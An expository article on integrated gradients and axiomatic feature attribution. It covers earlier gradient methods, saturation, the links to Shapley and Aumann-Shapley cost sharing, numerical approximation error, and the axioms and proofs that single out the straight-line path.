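# Integrated gradients and the axiomatic approach to feature attribution: the method, its variants and the impossibility theorems

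## Attributing a prediction to its inputs: the problem and the methods before 2017

Feature attribution divides the credit for one prediction of a machine learning model among the inputs to that prediction. When an image classifier labels a photograph "fireboat", an attribution gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the label. For a model that reads text, the numbers go to words, and for one that estimates insurance premiums, they go to items in the customer's credit record. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients, one of the best-known attribution methods, at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. To justify the method, they wrote down properties that any attribution should have and used them to guide its design, whereas earlier work had relied on experiments and on how the resulting pictures looked.

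They start with a function F that takes n numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a label. The prediction to be explained is F(x), where x is the input. It is compared with the prediction for a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of any signal (for photographs they used a black image). An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. They use a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with some idea of what would have happened without the cause. The choice of baseline was later disputed. The definition specifies the form of an attribution but not what "contribution" means, and most of the later arguments are about how to define it.

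Developers wanted attributions for debugging. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a text classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The explanations showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about religion and atheism, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version without many of these accidental cues scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model that generalized worse.

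The other motive was to help people judge whether to trust a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw explanations that marked the snow, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted experts to be able to check an image classifier's decisions. Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind a doctor who reads a retinal scan with a model's help. They also had in mind engineers who want to extract rules from a network, such as the rule that a question containing "total number" calls for a numeric answer.

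These people did not all want the same thing. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) worked on drug discovery, where a chemist needs to know which change to a compound would make it less toxic. The chemist is asking about inputs close to the current one, while a developer looking for a bug wants to know what the model relied on for a particular prediction.

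### Gradients and saliency maps

The attribution problem is easy for a linear model, F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. To see why a score is high, practitioners multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. The products add up to F(x) − b, the difference between the score and its value at an all-zero input.

A deep neural network has no such coefficients. It passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, each of which applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But at almost every input the network has a gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when only xᵢ changes slightly. In a linear model the gradient equals the coefficients, so it is a natural substitute for them.

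Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the class probability to explain single decisions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image classifiers. They approximated the class score near a given image by its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear function whose coefficients are the gradient. They measured each pixel's importance by the absolute value of its coefficient (for colour images, the largest across the three channels). Displayed as an image, these values form a saliency map, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. The maps carried information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues derived bounding boxes from them in a 2013 object localisation contest, using a network that had learned from image labels alone. They reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

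A gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in a pixel, not how much the pixel's current value contributed. Multiplying the gradient by the input restores the analogy with coefficient times value in a linear model. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found in *Not Just A Black Box* that this substantially improved the maps. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Gradient times input therefore implicitly uses an all-zero baseline.

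### Saturation

A first-order estimate is accurate only where the tangent line stays close to the function. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a network of one unit, a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises with slope 1 from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, the output therefore rises by 1, and all of that rise should be attributed to x, the only feature. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is the gradient times the input. This problem is called saturation, because the function is flat at the input even though the feature changed the output between the baseline and the input.

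Switching features off one at a time can also miss their contributions. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, so each appears to contribute nothing, although together they account for the whole output.

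Baehrens and colleagues had already conceded in 2009 that their method yields no meaningful explanation where the class probability is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured how often this happens in Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took thirty random photographs and multiplied all pixel intensities by a factor α that ran from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). The score of the winning class levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them it did so by about α = 0.2. The softmax, the last step, which converts raw scores into probabilities, was not the only cause, because the raw scores and the activity of intermediate layers levelled off too. They guessed that this saturation follows from successful training, because the gradients of important features fade once the network has learned them well.

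Their most telling example is a photograph that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. The researchers blacked out those areas and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant and the gradients were misleading. This doesn't quite follow, because an unchanged score can also mean that the areas are redundant, as the two-input network above shows. Still, background that the network can lose without any drop in confidence should not rank among the most important inputs.

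### DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the gradient with finite differences. The user picks a reference input as the baseline and runs it through the network to get a reference activation for every unit. For each nonlinear unit, DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input, then chains these ratios backwards through the layers as backpropagation chains derivatives. In the one-unit network, as x goes from 0 to 2, the quantity 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the contribution of x is ½ × 2 = 1, the whole rise in the output. Contributions always add up to the difference between the output and its reference value, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. In one of their tests, a network had to detect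 whether a DNA sequence contained both of two short patterns. DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while gradient times input missed one. DeepLIFT's weakness is that the chained ratios can depend on how a network arranges its computation internally, which later counted against it under the axioms.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic version, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to each one's activation times the connecting weight. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints, which several rules satisfy with different results. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that for networks built from piecewise linear units such as ReLUs, the basic rule reduces to gradient times input if the calculation includes the bias terms, so it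 has the same saturation problem. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless credit both LRP and DeepLIFT with avoiding this problem, which is hard to reconcile with the equivalence unless they meant one of the other LRP rules.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method behind the husky experiment, needs only a model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. It first divides the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then creates thousands of variants by deleting random subsets of the pieces and records the model's output for each. Finally, it fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and uses the model's few non-zero coefficients as the explanation. LIME is slow, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one Inception prediction takes around ten minutes. Sundararajan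 and colleagues add that the variants are not guaranteed to reach beyond the flat part of the function.

### Why experiments could not decide between them

By 2016 a practitioner could obtain several different maps for one prediction, and the obvious next step was to test which was right. One test is to erase the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues ran it in 2016 on 150 images, erasing 5,000 pixels (a tenth of each image) in steps of 100. Erasing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients, their own method, lowered the score more than erasing those ranked highest by plain gradients. They still distrusted the test, because an image with thousands of pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

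Another test computes the share of the attribution that falls inside hand-drawn outlines of objects. But a classifier may legitimately use the surroundings. In one example, a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, and nobody could tell from the picture whether that was a mistake.

More generally, they complained that no experiment they could think of showed whether a strange result came from the altered data, a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method. If a map highlights the snow behind a husky, the classifier may be relying on the snow, or the attribution method may be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that their classifier relied on snow because they had deliberately trained it that way, but nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model.

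Sundararajan and colleagues therefore began by choosing the properties an attribution method must have. One can prove whether a method has a given property, and a single counterexample on a tiny network is enough to show that it does not. Proving that a method has these properties rules it out as the source of an implausible attribution, but only to the extent that the properties capture what a contribution should be.

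### Sharing a joint cost

Economists already faced a similar problem. When several users share a telephone system, no measurement can show how much of the bill each user really caused. One way to divide the bill is to agree on principles for doing so.

Lloyd Shapley supplied the basic rule in 1953. Let the participants join one at a time in random order, charge each the extra cost that arises on joining, and average over all orders. Suppose that serving A alone costs 6, serving B alone costs 4, and serving both costs 8. If A joins first, A pays 6 and B pays 2; if B joins first, B pays 4 and A pays 4. The Shapley values are 5 for A and 3 for B, which add up to 8. In general, with n participants forming the set N and v(S) the cost of serving a group S,

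$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley proved that only this rule meets a short list of conditions. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could treat those conditions as accounting conventions for assigning costs.

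One can apply the rule to a model by treating features as participants and letting v(S) be the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces this use to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who explained individual classifications this way before SHAP, the best-known such method, appeared in 2017. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways.

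Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the theory in 1974 to cases where demands are divisible, such as minutes of telephone time. The definition in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, a later paper on the discrete case, treats every unit of every good as a separate player. With very many small units in random order, the units that have arrived at any moment contain the goods in nearly the same proportions as the final total. Demand therefore grows along a straight line from zero to the full amounts q = (q₁, …, qₙ), and each user pays the average marginal cost along that line times the quantity demanded:

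$$\text{share}_i = q_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\alpha q)\, d\alpha.$$

If the cost is C = (q₁ + q₂)² and two users demand 1 and 3, the total cost is 16. Marginal cost rises from 0 to 8 along the straight line from zero to these demands and averages 4, so the users pay 4 and 12. Charging them the final marginal cost of 8 per unit would collect 32, twice the total cost, and if the cost curve had levelled off by the end, this rule would collect nothing. Gradient times input has the same flaw when used to attribute a network's score, because it multiplies each input's full value by the gradient at the final point.

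According to the 2009 survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices*, Billera, Heath and Raanan were the first to apply the theory, using it in 1978 to set telephone billing rates. In *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), Billera and Heath proved that exactly one cost-allocation procedure has four desirable properties. Sundararajan applied integrals of this type to small polynomials in 2011. He, Taly and Yan later replaced the cost with the network's score and the demands with its features. They borrowed the economists' rule and also their method of justifying it by the properties it satisfies.

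## How integrated gradients computes an attribution

Integrated gradients (IG) replaces the gradient at the input, which saturation can make useless, with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

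The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the line from the baseline, at α = 0, to the input, at α = 1. For a photograph with a black baseline, the values in between give the same photograph at increasing brightness. The partial derivative is the rate at which the output responds to feature i at that point, and because α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of this rate along the line. The factor in front is the change in the feature's value from baseline to input, so a feature with the same value in both always gets an attribution of zero. In a linear model, the rate is the coefficient wᵢ everywhere, so the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

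### Why the attributions add up

Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. As α grows, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr).$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and each term on the right becomes one attribution:

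$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals. If the baseline's score is close to zero, as it is for a black image in Inception, the attributions divide up the input's score itself and are in the same units. This is useful when people use the score, as with an insurance premium, and not just the top label. Completeness fixes only the total, and other paths from the baseline to the input divide it differently.

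### Three examples by hand

For the saturated network from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the path runs through the points 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output, whereas gradient times input gave 0.

For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the path and averages 3/2. Multiplying this by 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 gives x₂ an attribution of 3 as well. The attributions add up to the output of 6, whereas gradient times input would give each feature 6, for a total of 12. The equal split follows from a general rule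 in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). For a product of powers and a zero baseline, each feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. The feature x₁ therefore gets 100/101 of the output of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂.

For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again from (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The output rises at rate 1 with x₁ and does not respond to x₂, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The Shapley value would give each ½. The 0 for x₂ means only that small changes in x₂ had no effect anywhere on this path. Setting x₂ alone back to 0 would still bring the output down from 1 to 0.

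### From an integral to a sum

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a large network, so software approximates it with m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The program builds the m intermediate inputs, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by x − x′. It requires only the gradient function that every deep learning library provides, and it takes about m times as much computation as an ordinary saliency map.

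On the saturated network, five steps put the points at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the result is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 51 steps, 25 points lie below the kink at x = 1, and the result is 2 × 25/51, or about 0.98. For any odd m, the error is exactly 1/m. For even m, one point lands on the kink, where the slope is undefined, and the result depends on the slope the software assigns there.

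Completeness lets the developer check the approximation without knowing the true integral. The developer adds up the attributions, compares the total with F(x) − F(x′) and raises the number of steps m if they differ too much. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because its network is highly nonlinear.

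The same check works for text. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and integrated gradients scales these numbers up from zero. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues had a model predict the word after "the shareholders claimed more". The attributions of the four words added up to 0.5322, close to the probability of 0.5307 that the model gave "than". The attribution for "more" was 0.6609, compared with a plain gradient of −0.0009. Negative attributions for "the" and "shareholders" lowered the total.

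### How many steps are enough

A total can be right while the individual attributions are wrong, because errors of opposite sign cancel. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured these errors by computing the integral exactly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the path divides into a finite number of segments, each with a constant gradient. Their algorithm finds the boundaries between segments, takes one gradient per segment and weights it by the segment's length. On three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, approximations with enough steps to pass the completeness check still differed from the exact attributions by 25%, 24% and 45% on average.

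The exact calculation took between 2,600 and 14,000 gradients per image on average. Getting within 5% of it took 137 to 269 with a left sum, which includes the baseline and leaves out the input, and 92 to 223 with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the left and right sums. The averages for these approximations exclude images that needed more than 1,000 gradients. Averaging the two sums can reduce the error. In the saturated network with five steps, the right sum is 0.8 and the left sum is 1.2, and their average is the correct value, 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule, although it did worse on some images. According to *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), evaluating each step at its midpoint can make the error shrink with the square of the step size when the function and path are smooth.

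On a larger classifier, even the totals converge slowly. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, used about 40,000 photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. The attributions missed the required total by 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, so twenty steps would be far too few for this network. They also placed the points more densely where the gradient changes fastest, around α = 0.1, where the photograph becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. This cut the error at 16 steps from 71% to 40% but made almost no difference at 128.

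The number of steps varies just as widely in recent work. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 on language models and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) explained a language model's output against 128 baselines, with 512 points for most of them and 2,048 for the last five. Weather forecasting seems to need far fewer steps. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), four steps recovered 99.42% of the change in a predicted temperature in one case, but accuracy varied between cases, so the paper recommends eight. On 1,012 images labelled "3", *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) came within 1% of the total with eight steps but used 64. The last two papers also compared individual attributions with those from a finer grid, a check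 worth making before ranking features because it can catch errors that cancel in the total.

Two other papers from 2026 remove the error instead of reducing it. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model for graphs, such as molecules, that replaces each ReLU with a quadratic function, so the score is a polynomial in the inputs. With four such blocks, the gradient along the path has degree at most 15, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly from eight points. Accuracy on five datasets stayed within one percentage point of an ordinary network's. The guarantee does not cover networks with ReLUs, softmax outputs or attention, which rules out most models in use. *IG-Lens* (2026) credits whole layers of a language model and adds up changes in the output between neighbouring points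 instead of gradients. The total is then right for any number of steps, so it can't be used to detect a bad approximation.

### Kinks and flat stretches

Using more steps does not help when the integral is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The path runs along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the function has a kink, so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on it. The 2017 proof of completeness assumes that F is differentiable almost everywhere, but the example meets this condition because a line has no area, so the whole path can lie where F is not differentiable. Software still returns numbers, which depend on how it breaks ties. Such ties can occur in practice, for instance when an image classifier takes the maximum over neighbouring positions in a patch of uniform colour.

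Attributions can also jump close to a kink. At (1.01, 1) all the credit for max(x₁, x₂) goes to x₁, and at (1, 1.01) all of it goes to x₂. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that in networks with ReLU or max units, the attributions can change by more than any fixed multiple of the change in the input. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, so do the attributions. Kinks that the path merely crosses are harmless, and the attributions then equal the limit of those for a smoothed version of the network as the smoothing goes to zero.

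A more common difficulty is that the output barely changes along much of the path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its change. For Inception-v3, this point was at α = 0.28 on average across 2,500 photographs. The remaining 72% of the path contributed a tenth of the change in the output, yet its attributions were about 2.5 times as large in magnitude as those from the first 28%.

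The output can stay flat along the path even when gradients are large, because all the pixels change together and the effects of large positive and negative derivatives can cancel. This cannot happen in the one-unit network, which has only a single feature. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) shows the same pattern in a photograph whose score hardly changed after α = 0.3 while the gradients stayed large, and proposes changing the path in response.

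Miglani and colleagues found that the flat part produced noisier maps than the steep part, and that the full map looked more like the noisier ones. They also erased pixels in order of rank and compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels. On Inception-v3, the steep part alone scored 0.28, the full map 0.25 and the flat part 0.16, and two other classifiers gave the same order. Erasure tests are imperfect, but the agreement across three networks suggests that the flat part mostly adds noise. In one example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the gradients at α = 0.02 alone gave an excellent explanation.

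These measurements used the raw class score, before the softmax. If a developer explains the probability p instead, the gradient through the class's own score is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is almost zero when the model is confident. The flat part then contributes less to the average, but this does not solve the problem in general. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the path before relying on the average.

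### What the method showed in 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated IG on an image classifier, a model for retinal scans, two text models and a chemistry model. For the classifier, Inception, they compared the IG maps with those from gradient times input and judged by eye that IG better reflected the distinctive features of each photograph. In 2016 they had also compared IG with plain gradients on 100 photographs, using the test with hand-drawn outlines. On 82 of them, a larger share of the attribution fell inside the outline with IG than with plain gradients, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

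One of the text models sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for. Its attributions largely agreed with handwritten rules, such as "how many" for a number, but they also showed that the name "charles" triggered a yes/no answer. When the other model translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, most of the credit for "und" went to "and", and most of the credit for "Morgen" went to "morning". These results are reassuring, but they show only that the attributions match what a reader already expects.

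The chemistry results are better evidence, because the attributions led Sundararajan and colleagues to a fault that they could confirm without them. The networks predicted whether a molecule is active against a biological target from a list of its atoms and pairs of atoms. In one molecule, pairs joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network called W1N2, five carbon atoms of the same molecule each received exactly 0.0043, although one was bonded to an oxygen and another was not. The researchers checked the architecture and found that W1N2 had only one convolution layer, the kind that combines information about neighbouring atoms, so any two atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed identically. The network's accuracy was good despite this fault, perhaps because an atom's type and bonds already reveal most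 of what its neighbours are. If so, the researchers suggested, a simpler model that treats a molecule as a bag of atoms could predict just as well.

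## The axioms and the claim that they single out one method

Averaging gradients along a straight line gives attributions with the right total, but so do many other procedures. Sundararajan and colleagues defended their choice with six axioms. They argued that most earlier methods break an axiom that every attribution method should satisfy. They also argued that only path methods satisfy four of the axioms, and that adding symmetry leaves only the straight path.

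| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. | A loan applicant differs from the baseline applicant only in income and gets a different score, so income gets some credit. |
| Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero. | For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², x₂ gets 0. |
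| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. | It makes no difference whether a network computes 2x or x + x. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). | If the score is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 at the input, the attributions add up to 0.8. |
| Linearity | The attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. | A pixel that gets 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another gets 0.4 in the average of the two. |
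| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. | If a model depends only on x₁ + x₂, both features get the same at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). |

The 2017 paper calls the dummy axiom "sensitivity (b)", and some later papers call completeness "efficiency", a name from the economics of cost sharing. The case for IG depends on which methods the axioms exclude together, although each axiom looks modest by itself.

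### Methods that break an axiom

Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a), as the earlier example of the saturated network shows. But they satisfy implementation invariance, because a derivative depends only on the function.

Two methods published in 2014, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, change what happens when backpropagation passes through a ReLU, and both discard negative signals there. To show that this breaks sensitivity, Sundararajan and colleagues use the network

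$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

With x₁ fixed at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. Because x₂ lowers the output, the signal sent back to its ReLU is negative. Both methods drop that signal, so they give x₂ an attribution of zero at every input.

DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity (a) but breaks implementation invariance. The counterexample compares f with a second network,

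$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks compute the same function because both return 0 when x₁ is below 1, and above 1 subtracting the 1 before or after the inner ReLU gives the same result. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. In f, the inner ReLU passes on the whole change in x₁. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so it passes on half the change. DeepLIFT therefore gives x₁ a contribution of 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ a contribution of −1 × ½ = −0.5. In g, x₁ − 1 rises from −1 to 2, and the inner ReLU passes on two thirds of this change. The outer ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, and it passes on the whole change, so x₁ gets 3 × ⅔ = 2 and x₂ gets −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

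Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule. Derivatives multiply along a chain of functions, so backpropagation returns the same gradient whichever intermediate quantities a network uses. They write that ratios of finite changes do not multiply in this way, but their formula describes a single chain, where the ratios do multiply because the change in the intermediate quantity cancels. The problem arises when a unit combines several features. A function determines its partial derivatives at a point, but when two features change together by finite amounts, the change in the output does not determine a separate ratio for each. DeepLIFT takes these ratios from the intermediate units, which differ between f and g.

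The 2017 paper reports that LRP also gives different attributions for f and g. This must refer to a version other than the basic rule, which reduces to gradient times input and so depends only on the function. DeepSHAP, a variant of SHAP that works through a network layer by layer, has the same defect. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) illustrate it in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with the product x₁x₂x₃, an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, x₁ gets half instead. The Shapley value, applied to the whole function at once, gives each feature a third.

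The axiom matters in practice because many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, and training may end at any of them depending on where it started. A developer who retrains a model and gets the same function does not want the explanation to change.

### From the axioms to paths

A path method follows some path γ(t) from the baseline, at t = 0, to the input, at t = 1, and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way:

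$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

On the straight line, γᵢ′(t) is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula becomes IG. Other paths can give very different attributions. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives each feature 3. If the path first raises x₁ to 2 and then x₂ to 3, the product stays at zero until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets all 6, whereas x₁ gets all 6 if the path raises x₂ first.

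Every path method satisfies implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, for the same reasons IG does. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy all four axioms. For the proof, they cited a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004.

A lemma that Lundstrom and colleagues proved in 2022 helps explain why the axioms lead to gradients. Suppose that two models have the same partial derivative with respect to xᵢ everywhere. Then the difference between the models does not depend on xᵢ. By the dummy axiom, xᵢ gets zero attribution for the difference, and by linearity it gets the same attribution in both models. For a given input and baseline, a feature's attribution can therefore depend only on its own partial derivative. By Friedman's theorem, a method that also satisfies completeness must integrate these derivatives along paths from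 the baseline to the input.

His theorem has to allow averages over many paths as well as single paths, because an average of two methods that satisfy the four axioms also satisfies them.

### From paths to the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues used symmetry to choose among the paths. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates the idea with the product x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution of x₁ is the area of the unit square below the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. Both areas are ½ if the path is the diagonal. The curve x₂ = x₁² instead gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, although the two features play the same role in the function and have the same values at both endpoints.

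This example alone doesn't rule out every curve. A path that runs below the diagonal for a while and then above it can still cut the square into equal halves. The proof therefore uses a function that responds only on one side. Suppose that the path leaves the diagonal at (a, a), stays below it, so that x₁ is ahead of x₂, and returns at (b, b). Let the function equal x₁x₂ where this product lies between a² and b², and hold it constant at a² below that range and at b² above it. The function is still symmetric. If neither feature ever turns back, it is constant along the path before (a, a) and after (b, b), so only the stretch between them matters. There,

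$$A_1 = \int x_2\,dx_1 \;<\; \int x_1\,dx_1 = \frac{b^2 - a^2}{2} = \int x_2\,dx_2 \;<\; \int x_1\,dx_2 = A_2.$$

The two features get different attributions, which breaks symmetry. No path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can therefore leave the diagonal.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published this version of the proof in 2025. The 2017 version has the same structure but contains mistakes that are easy to fix. Its function has two conflicting values at some points, and its integrals leave out the rates at which the features change. More seriously, the proof covers only features with equal starting values and equal final values, whereas the theorem is that IG is the only symmetry-preserving path method for all inputs.

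### Averages over paths: the Shapley value

Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that other methods, including the Shapley value, also satisfy all the axioms if a method may average over several paths. Each order in which the Shapley value adds the features is a path along the edges of a box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners, whereas IG follows the diagonal between them.

This is why the two methods disagree about min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where IG gives all the credit to x₁. On the edges of the box, whichever feature changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so the Shapley value gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. One can defend IG's answer by pointing out that x₁ is the bottleneck, and the Shapley value's by pointing out that the output would be zero without either feature. (For a similar example,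 the minimum at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but this is a slip. Their own formula gives ½ each.)

The two methods differ more on (x₁ + x₂)³. At (5, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 216. IG divides it in the ratio 5 to 1, giving 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. x₁ adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, so it gets 170 and x₂ gets 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find IG's answer "a bit more principled", since the function depends only on the total and x₁ supplies five sixths of it. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each feature half.

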